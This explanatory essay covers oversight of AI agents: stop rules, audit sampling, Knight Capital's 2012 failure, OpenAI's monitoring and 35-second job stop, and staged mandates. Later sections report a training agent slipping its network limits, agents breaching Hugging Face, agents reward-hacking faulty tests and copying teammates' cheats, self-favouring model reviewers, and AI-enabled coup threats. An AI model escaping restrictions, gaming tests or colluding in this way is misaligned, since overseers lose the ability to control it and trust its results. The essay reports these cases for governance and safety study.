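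The company can also have the agent stop if nobody responds to an alert. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, a flagged process halts unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This makes sense when a needless halt costs less than waiting. Suppose one alert in ten is real, a real fault loses $3,000 a minute, and finding the cause takes 20 minutes. Letting the agent run during the investigation then costs $6,000 on average, while stopping it may only delay some invoices.

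Actions are easiest to reverse when they affect things the company controls. An engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but recovering a mistaken payment may require the recipient's cooperation. A regular supplier will usually return an overpayment or deduct it from the next invoice, but a thief won't. The company should rate an action as reversible only if someone has tested the reversal, and should record how long reversal remains possible.

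### What a sample can find

Suppose an auditor examines a random share *s* of an agent's actions and spots a fault in an examined action with probability *d*. The auditor finds any particular fault with probability *sd*, so the chance of finding at least one of *k* faults is

1 − (1 − *sd*)ᵏ.

With *s* = 5% and *d* = 80%, the auditor has a 4% chance (*sd*) of finding any single faulty payment. If the agent has made 20 faulty payments, the chance of finding at least one is 56%, and it takes 74 to raise that chance to 95%. If the agent keeps repeating one mistake, the first instance the auditor catches will on average be the 25th (1/*sd*). At $2,000 each, that is $50,000 in bad payments, plus any the agent makes between the 25th mistake and the audit.

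Sampling can reveal a pattern, but it is almost useless against a single irreversible act. Checking every payment afterwards would raise the chance of finding a single fault to 80%, but it would not recover the money.

The formula also holds only if the auditor's misses are unrelated. If all 20 faulty payments use the same convincing forgery, a bigger sample may not help.

The company can get more from the same hours by auditing risky payments at a higher rate. The 392 unread payments a day add up to 7,840 in 20 working days, and a 5% sample covers 392 of them. Suppose the company instead audits 40% of the riskiest tenth, such as large payments and payments to recently added suppliers. That takes 314 of the 392 audits and leaves 78, enough to cover 1.1% of the other 7,056 payments.

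| Faults in the month | Chance of finding at least one, 5% of everything | Chance with the weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| One, in a risky payment | 4% | 32% |
| One, in an ordinary payment | 4% | 0.9% |
| 20, half of them in risky payments | 56% | 98% |
| 20, all in ordinary payments | 56% | 16% |

The weighted sample is much better if the company is right about where the faults are and much worse if it is wrong, which is a good reason to keep auditing some ordinary payments. The auditor also can't just count the faults. Each one found among the ordinary payments represents roughly 113, because the auditor had only a 0.9% chance of finding it, while each one found among the risky payments represents about three. An estimate based on one or two finds is very rough, but a raw count would be misleading evidence for changing the agent's mandate.

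Even with weighting, the auditor would miss a single fault in a risky payment about two times in three, which is too often for a payment that could bankrupt the company.

### What stockbrokers have to do

Stockbrokers have faced this problem for years, because their software sends orders far faster than anyone could approve them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. As SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, a broker's systems must block:

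- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself above a preset credit or capital threshold;
- orders that exceed set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires that surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately. With limited exceptions, risk controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer therefore can't loosen the limits on its own orders, much as an AI agent shouldn't be able to edit its own mandate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

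The rule requires procedures that manage the risks of market access, and in its case against Knight Capital, the SEC counted a plan for disconnecting a faulty system among those procedures. The rule does not separately list a *kill switch*, the traders' name for a control that cuts a system off from the market.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a large US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that switched on this old code. The old code had counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting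 the code.

When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which kept sending new orders for shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million on them.

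Most of the controls that could have limited the loss existed in some form. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working block would have stopped orders almost at once. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

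An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also hadn't told its technical staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They left the router running while they looked for the fault, then tried to reverse the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This switched on the old code there too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted customers' orders, which may be why they tried to repair it first. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $51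 million, and stopping after 35 seconds to about $6 million.

So a stop switch needs a rule for when to use it. The manufacturer could tell whoever is on call to stop the payment agent if its daily total reaches twice the usual amount, and look for the cause afterwards. That person shouldn't need a manager's permission or face blame for a false alarm. The company should also practise stopping the agent. In its compliance review, Knight had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

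The SEC also found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. This would have been an ordinary approval step, applied to the software installation rather than to any of the millions of orders that followed. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### OpenAI's fast stop and its few approvals

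OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar arrangement for the company's own models. Approving each action isn't practical in OpenAI's research. The company combined 10,000 agents for one mathematics problem, and nobody individually examines the huge number of actions involved in training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

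At OpenAI, humans make the major decisions about whether a model moves from isolated research to everyday use by staff, and then to customers. Before each move, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. The move to staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

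The protection these reviews provide depends on who can refuse approval. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for releasing a model, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders are also responsible for the company's commercial success, so the committee has to be willing to challenge them.

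Between the transitions, OpenAI relies on isolation, monitoring and a fast stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or suspends the job itself.
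2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the servers that run the model check whether it still has permission and refuse.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests that depend on it. The stop works even if a researcher forgot to build one into the program. That kind of gap hurt Knight. The stop covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its public services, which have their own shutdown procedures.

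An incident on 20 September shows how much delay an automatic stop can prevent. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes in the rule OpenAI had announced the month before.

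If a working stop had followed the alert within 35 seconds, the agent would have had access for under 13 minutes. Detection would have taken 12 of those minutes, so even an instant stop would have made little difference. Detection can also take much longer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) reports that the breach went on for three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible.

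A stop also works only on systems that the company controls. Halting a model's output won't recall a message it has sent and may not end a program it has started on another machine. Stan reports similar doubts about proposed US laws on AI kill switches, because large models run in data centres around the world and a developer may not control all of those centres.

OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and it hasn't shown how often the reviews at transitions find something that earlier tests missed. The design is still sensible, because approvals at only a few transitions give reviewers time to study the evidence, and the stop covers the actions in between, which are too many for anyone to read.

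### Where prior approval matters most

These controls change the break-even calculation for a review. The loss that counts is what remains after the limit, the reversal and the stop have done their work. If harm builds up steadily, this is roughly

irreversible loss per minute × minutes until the agent stops,

up to whatever the hard limit allows. The minutes include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to act.

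In the earlier example, a first review saved money if a harmful proposal cost the company more than about $1,600, and a second review did if it cost more than about $7,700. Suppose the agent overpays a regular supplier by $10,000 and the company can recover $9,000. The $1,000 loss is too small to justify a review. If the $10,000 goes instead to a thief who moves it within minutes, the company loses the whole sum, and two reviews are worth their cost.

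Prior approval therefore matters most where harm is irreversible and happens faster than the company can notice it and stop the agent, as with a $400,000 transfer to a new supplier or confidential drawings sent outside the company. Thousands of wrong entries in an internal price list usually don't meet these conditions, even if the agent makes them in a second, because an engineer can restore yesterday's version before anyone uses them. An agent that wrongly deletes one archive folder a week does permanent damage, but slowly enough that an audit can catch it and the company can stop the agent before most of the archive is lost.

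Installing new software is easy to undo at first, but the software can then take thousands of actions that are hard to undo. A second person should therefore check a new version of a payment agent before it goes live, even if very few of its individual payments need such a check.

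## Widening and withdrawing an agent's mandate

A payment agent that passes a check before it goes live still has no record at the company. Someone has to decide how much it may do at first and what would justify letting it do more. For the manufacturer, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What moves it up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommend payments, which a clerk then enters | 500 recommendations with few faults and no serious ones | Nothing, since this is the lowest stage |
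| Acting with approval | Prepare each payment and send it once the finance officer agrees | About 1,850 checked proposals in a row without a serious fault | Corrections that take longer than preparing payments by hand |
| Acting alone | Pay matched invoices of up to $10,000 to known suppliers | A new decision for each higher limit | One payment to a wrong account, four small faults in 1,000 audited payments, or a new software version |

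The starting mandate should be narrow, and it helps if the agent has already made its early mistakes in a sandbox. Fortune (2026) reports the case for letting agents fail safely there before they touch live systems.

Before the trial starts, the company should decide what evidence it will require. Otherwise, people who like the agent will find reasons to accept whatever it achieves. The evidence should cover what the agent proposed, not what the company paid, because the finance officer will have corrected some proposals.

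The agent's owner can propose a wider mandate but shouldn't approve it alone, since the owner's department gets the savings. At the manufacturer, the head of accounts payable could propose the change and the chief financial officer could decide. One person, such as whoever is on call, should be able to narrow the mandate alone, because a week of needless approvals usually does less harm than a week of bad payments.

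Not every small fault should trigger a return. Suppose the company tolerates one small fault per 1,000 payments. An agent that meets this standard has only a 2% chance of making four or more faults in 1,000 payments. If its true rate is five per 1,000, that chance rises to almost 75%. However, the company should suspend the agent immediately after a payment to a thief's account.

### How much a clean record proves

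Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each decision, and the failures are independent. The chance of *n* clean decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the company can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

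At 400 payments a day, the manufacturer would reach 30,000 payments in 75 working days, which is enough if someone checks every payment and notices every fault. If the checkers notice only 80% of faults, it needs 37,500 payments. Once the agent acts alone and auditors check only a 5% sample, noticing 80% of the faults in it, the same assurance would take 750,000 payments, or about eight years. The company should therefore collect most of its evidence while people still check every payment.

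How much evidence it needs depends on the stakes. If a review costs *c* and catches a share *d* of failures, and each failure loses *L* after any recovery, dropping the review saves money when *p* is below *c*/(*dL*). Combining this with the 3/*n* bound gives

*n* ≈ 3*dL*/*c*.

In the earlier example, a first review cost about $13 per file and caught 80% of harmful proposals. If a failure costs $10,000, the company needs about 1,850 clean decisions before it can justify dropping that review, and it makes that many payments in less than a week. For purchases where a failure costs $400,000, it needs about 74,000 clean decisions, which would take more than 3,000 years at two purchases a month. After a clean first year, the upper bound on the failure rate for these purchases would still be about 12%.

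Delegating a decision to an agent requires the most evidence when a mistake would be severe, which is usually when the least evidence is available. An agent's record on small payments is poor evidence of how it would handle a large purchase, which may involve a new supplier, negotiated terms and a thief who has put more work into a forgery.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the risk stays the same. A new model version may fix old faults and introduce others, so the company can't simply add new decisions to the old count. One option is to give old decisions less weight. If each counts for a tenth, a record of 30,000 shrinks to 3,000, and the agent needs 27,000 more clean decisions to return to 30,000. The weight is a matter of judgement, but running the new version on old invoices would help to set it. If the task changes, the company needs a separate count, because years of domestic payments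 are weak evidence of how the agent will handle foreign suppliers.

A company can reset the count only if it knows something has changed. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that most of the firms it studied didn't effectively track changes at their suppliers. A contract for an agent should therefore require the vendor to announce new versions.

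### Updating the mandate after each outcome

A company can also revise its estimate after each new outcome. In the standard Bayesian method for failure rates, it starts with a belief equivalent to having seen *a* failures and *b* successes, then adds 1 to *a* for each new failure and 1 to *b* for each new success. The expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the manufacturer starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, an expected failure rate of 1%. After 900 clean payments, the estimate falls to 0.1%. This is below 0.16%, the threshold for dropping a $13 review when the potential loss is $10,000, so the agent may act alone. One failure then doubles the estimate to 0.2%, and the finance officer starts approving payments again. About 230 more clean payments would bring the estimate back under the threshold. If failures kept coming, correcting the agent would eventually cost more than doing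 the work by hand, and the company would take the task back. This rule needs fewer clean decisions than the 3/*n* bound because it uses the expected rate instead of a cautious upper limit. However, its result depends on the starting belief.

Dixon proposes a more ambitious policy, in which an organisation gives the AI's recommendation a weight *α* and recalculates it for each decision. The organisation then does

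*α* × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − *α*) × (recommendation of an independently validated method).

The belief in this policy concerns the hidden state of the environment, such as whether a market is in a slump, and not the AI's reliability. Past reliability is a separate input, for which Dixon gives no updating formula. The calculation has four steps:

1. Carry the last belief forward, using the probabilities that one state turns into another. This gives a predicted probability Π(*i*) for each state *i*.
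2. Combine it with the AI's evidence *q*(*i*). The new belief is *b*(*i*) = *q*(*i*)Π(*i*) / Σ *q*(*j*)Π(*j*).
3. Calculate the "Belief-at-Risk", *H*(1 + *D*)*C*. *H* measures how uncertain the belief is on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* how far it has moved since last time (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *C* the expected loss.
4. Choose the *α* with the best expected return, now and later, after subtracting penalties for operational risk, for *α* times the Belief-at-Risk, for departing from the validated method and for the cost of intervening.

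Suppose the manufacturer's usual formula gives an order of 60 tonnes of steel, and an agent recommends 100 because the price is low. Yesterday the company put the chance of a slump at 20%. Slumps start with probability 10% and persist with probability 80%, so the predicted chance for today is 24%. The agent's evidence indicates a slump with 70% probability, which raises the belief to 42%. If the larger order would lose $10,000 in a slump and nothing otherwise, the Belief-at-Risk is about $4,700. If the evidence had instead indicated a slump with 10% probability, the belief would have fallen to 3% and the Belief-at-Risk to about $80.

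To simplify the last step, suppose *α* can only be 0, ½ or 1, the agent's plan is worth $3,000 more than the usual one, and departing from the usual plan costs $1,000 × *α*². The example leaves out later decisions and the other two penalties. The company sets *λ*, the weight on Belief-at-Risk, according to how cautious it wants to be.

| Agent's evidence of a slump | *λ* | Score at *α* = 0, ½, 1 | Order |
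|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | $0, $1,230, $1,959 | 100 tonnes |
| 70% | 0.5 | $0, $72, −$356 | 80 tonnes |
| 70% | 1 | $0, −$1,106, −$2,713 | 60 tonnes |

The blending suits quantities better than yes-or-no decisions, because a company can buy 80 tonnes as a compromise but can't half-change a supplier's bank details. The risk measure also falls as the company nears certainty of a bad outcome, because *H* shrinks as doubt disappears. If the company were 99% sure of a slump, the Belief-at-Risk would fall to about $2,000, and the other terms would have to stop the order. Dixon does allow for other risk measures.

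The tests used simulated markets and a replay of real market data with altered AI outputs, so no organisation has yet shown that the policy works in practice. In the simulations, Dixon compared the policy with five simpler rules under four levels of AI quality. It scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, and second best when the AI was persistently poor. The score probably favoured the policy, because both penalise delegation under risk in much the same way. On investment performance alone, the policy tied for first in the average rankings with a simple confidence threshold.

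The policy worked best as protection against AI failure. When a fragile AI failed, following it blindly lost 2.5% a year on average, while the policy gained 5.6%, slightly more than the validated method's 5.3%. With a perfect AI, the policy earned 6.1%, compared with 8.9% for following the AI throughout. In the replay, as Dixon improved the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's average weight from 26% to 76%, as designed, but the return per unit of risk (the Sharpe ratio) fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

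### Amazon's disputed sign-off

If Amazon's account of its March 2026 outages is right, an agent can contribute to serious damage even when it only gives advice. Four serious incidents hit the company's retail site in a week, and one kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes.

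Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune that only one incident involved AI, that none involved AI-written code and that the company required no such sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The published evidence is inconclusive. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and only the earlier one named AI-assisted changes as a factor. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, relying on a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews before each release. A rule like that could add approvals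 without singling out AI, so it may be compatible with Amazon's denial. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has given outsiders no data to analyse the causes with.

### More signatures or smaller releases

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the disputed sign-off as fact. It recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers, and ways to reverse those changes. Senior review has some merit here, since a senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date.

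DORA, a research programme on software delivery, warns against responding to failures with heavier approvals. Its 2019 research found no evidence that formal review by people outside the team was associated with fewer failed changes. Such reviews slow releases, so teams pack more into each one, and larger releases are riskier. DORA still recommends that a colleague review each change, supported by automated tests. A senior engineer on the same team could do this review, so the objection applies mainly to approvers outside the team.

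The FCA, the British regulator, found a similar pattern in more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and some boards refused none all year. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, but so did firms with longer-established governance, which is a reason not to dismiss approvals altogether. Both sets of findings are correlations and predate today's coding agents.

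The alternative is to expose fewer customers to a bad change. *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends releasing changes in waves of increasing size, starting with a single server or similar unit. AWS's *Deploy changes with automation* explains that automatic rollback can then restore the last working version. Suppose a fault blocks every purchase it reaches. If the first wave serves 1% of customers and rollback takes 30 minutes, the company loses as much as in an 18-second outage of the whole site.

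Staged release is the better fix for faults that show quickly and are easy to undo, because nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. Amazon itself said its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Senior review makes more sense for changes that engineers can't split into smaller parts, or that could do lasting harm in the first stage, such as exposing customers' data.

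A company can also widen an agent's mandate in stages, as One New Zealand does with small groups of customers. The manufacturer might let its agent pay 1% of suppliers on its own, then 10%, pausing after each step long enough for suppliers to complain about missing money.

### Why mandates rarely shrink

The remaining approvals look more wasteful with each month that passes without a visible failure, and people facing a deadline have a reason to skip them. Companies are then tempted to save money by cutting the staff who did the approving. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. After a dispute over AI and an outage in Amazon's cloud services, the newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that mandatory peer reviews would require the people Amazon had been laying off.

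The manufacturer could end up in the same position. Reviewing all 400 daily payments again, at six minutes each, would take 40 hours a day, or five full-time reviewers. If the finance officer's four hours are the only review time available, 360 payments will still be waiting at the end of the first day. She will be under great pressure to restore the agent's mandate, whatever the reason for withdrawing it.

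Before widening an agent's mandate, the company should work out who would do the work if it had to narrow the mandate again. It may be enough to hand only the kind of payment that went wrong back to employees, or to arrange temporary help from an outside accounting firm. The mandate should also expire unless someone renews it, so that narrowing it doesn't always depend on someone admitting a mistake.

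### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Reviewers who remain may be out of practice. The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4% before. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes this as a signal, not a demonstrated effect, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison that other changes could have distorted.

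A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
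| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after using AI as before, but this comparison didn't adjust for differences between patients. The change for experienced doctors was not statistically significant either, but the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial had no control group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

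In both studies the doctors kept performing examinations themselves. A finance officer whose agent pays 392 of 400 invoices gets much less practice than they did, so her skill may fade faster, though neither study tested this.

She could keep in practice by spending two hours a day reviewing 20 randomly chosen payments without seeing the agent's recommendations. The company could also plant errors among them and compare her catch rate with her rate before the agent's mandate grew. With about 80 planted errors in each period, the company would probably detect a fall from 80% to 60%. If her rate has dropped that far, she needs retraining before the company can count on her to take over the payments again.

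## What is lost when agents replace colleagues who could object

The people who used to handle the manufacturer's purchases also served as a check on them, though no responsibility matrix recorded this. Suppose the operations director wants to buy $400,000 worth of overpriced parts from a cousin's firm, which is already a supplier, and splits the purchase into 41 orders to keep each below $10,000. A buyer would have to enter the orders, and an accounts clerk would have to pay 41 invoices. Either could work slowly, ask what was going on, refuse, or call the auditor.

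If agents do this work, the purchasing agent places the orders and the payment agent finds that every invoice matches. The director's signature and the $10,000 limit remain, but the only other person involved is the dock clerk, who counts crates and never sees the prices. A cap on payments to any one supplier might catch this scheme, if someone had thought to set one.

### Checks that leave no record

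A refusal can matter even when it doesn't stop the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order the same evening. But the two refusals had alerted the country, and a new prosecutor was in place within two weeks. When an agent refuses, the person who gave the order may be the only one who finds out.

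Colleagues who can object also hold up good decisions, leak confidential plans and obstruct policies they dislike. A company that automates their work will notice when these problems stop, but it probably won't notice that it has lost a check on its decisions, because that check often works by deterrence. A director who expects questions from accounts may never place an order that accounts would question.

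The number of people who could object also matters. If an abuse requires the help of 20 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The true figure is probably lower, because real colleagues fear the same boss and so don't decide independently. But if the 20 are copies of one model, each with the same 5% chance, and all respond alike to the same order, the chance that any of them reports it is only 5%.

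### Leaders who no longer need anyone

The strongest version of this argument concerns governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their main argument has three premises:

1. Seizing power has so far required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse.
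2. AI systems will become capable of doing those people's work.
3. Leaders could make the systems loyal to themselves alone.

If all three hold, a leader no longer has to win human supporters. The report describes two other ways to reach the same end. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems that pass security tests, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

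The first premise is the most secure. The second is a demanding forecast, because a coup needs people with weapons as well as people with computers. However, it might be enough for a leader to replace only the units and offices most likely to refuse. The third premise depends on choices that developers and governments can still make, so most of the proposed safeguards address it.

The report recommends that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The proposals are sensible, but nobody can test them against a real coup.

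According to a comment on the report's LessWrong post, a leader who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and has few people left to control it if it turns out to have other aims. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but it makes any attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

The main reply is that developers can build agents that refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt the person it works for. A law-following agent serves that person within the law and refuses illegal orders. The paper proposes that the law impose duties on agents without giving them rights.

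The case is strongest in government, where it is often difficult to sue or prosecute someone afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI warden deceives the medical staff in the same way, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the software isn't a legal person, the staff didn't know the note was forged, and the state may be immune.

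The paper therefore proposes testing agents before they take sensitive government jobs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that agents must obey the law even when told not to, so a useful test has to include instructions to break it. Congress could also declare official acts by agents that haven't passed void.

If this worked, a well-designed agent might always refuse to break the law, whereas human staff sometimes break it out of fear, greed or loyalty. But the agent would replace only part of what colleagues do. A buyer can also object to the 41 orders, which may violate company policy without clearly breaking a law, and to the many harmful decisions that are legal.

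### Who interprets the law, and who can change the agent

An agent that follows the law needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but some rules that bind the US executive branch are unlikely to reach a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether an agent could refuse an order that the president had declared lawful.

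Giving courts the last word also means that one judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once. To reduce this risk, the paper suggests panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. It has no similar remedy for autocracies, where human police officers sometimes overlook violations but an agent that rigorously follows the law could become a tool of repression.

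Strict obedience has drawbacks in democracies too. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Someone must also decide whether agents follow a law's wording or its purpose. Some workshop participants worried that treating agents as having duties would draw attention away from their developers, just as naming only the loan officer as responsible protects the people who chose the bank's software.

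The most serious difficulty is that a leader with enough access can retrain an agent, rewrite its instructions or switch to another model, perhaps without anyone noticing. A leader who can't persuade a human official to break the law has to dismiss the official, which other people notice. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that alignment research undermines the idea that developers can durably build in legal compliance. The original proposal for law-following AI concedes that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that an agent will comply. Whoever proposes an order that an agent might refuse therefore shouldn't be able to change the agent.

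### When one agent sees another cheat

Agents that follow a rule when working alone may abandon it in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It also had instructions not to bypass tests and to report any task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to get past the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

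In several experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. These results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

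The gap between 4% and 94% may exaggerate the effect of the example, because those cheats arose naturally and some problems may have led to more cheating than others. When Vaid controlled how many cheats appeared in the record, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. One sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, probably contributed to the high starting rate of 44%. In another experiment, that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

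The reviewer in the last row was the same model as the workers, but it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated. No comparison group saw an empty record, so we can't tell how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. Rejecting a cheat still keeps it out of the finished work, but if other agents can still read the rejected version, the reviewer may have many more cheats to catch.

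Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. A company can't infer from this that one vendor's models are safe, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments show that the number of agents on a team is a poor measure of how many would object independently, but people also follow bad examples, and without a human group the experiments can't show that agents conform more than employees.

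### Reviewers that prefer their own work

A reviewing agent may also favour work that resembles its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. If an employee and an agent submit competing proposals, a reviewer running the same model as that agent may therefore be biased, and may reject the employee's objection even when the employee is right.

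Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. Removing the author's name may not be enough either, since a model may recognise its own style. In the older experiments in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 was already significantly better at this than two weaker models.

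### Rebuilding the checks

Using a reviewer from another model family should reduce self-preference, and Vaid's results show that models can react very differently to the same cheat. But Vaid didn't test a reviewer from a different family, and such a reviewer may still share the first model's judgement. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026), an exploratory test that cost less than $20, found surprisingly similar preferences across families on many questions about AI strategy and the long-term future. Models disagreed more about human authority, which is encouraging for getting a second opinion on an abuse of power. The company still has to test both models on the same planted errors.

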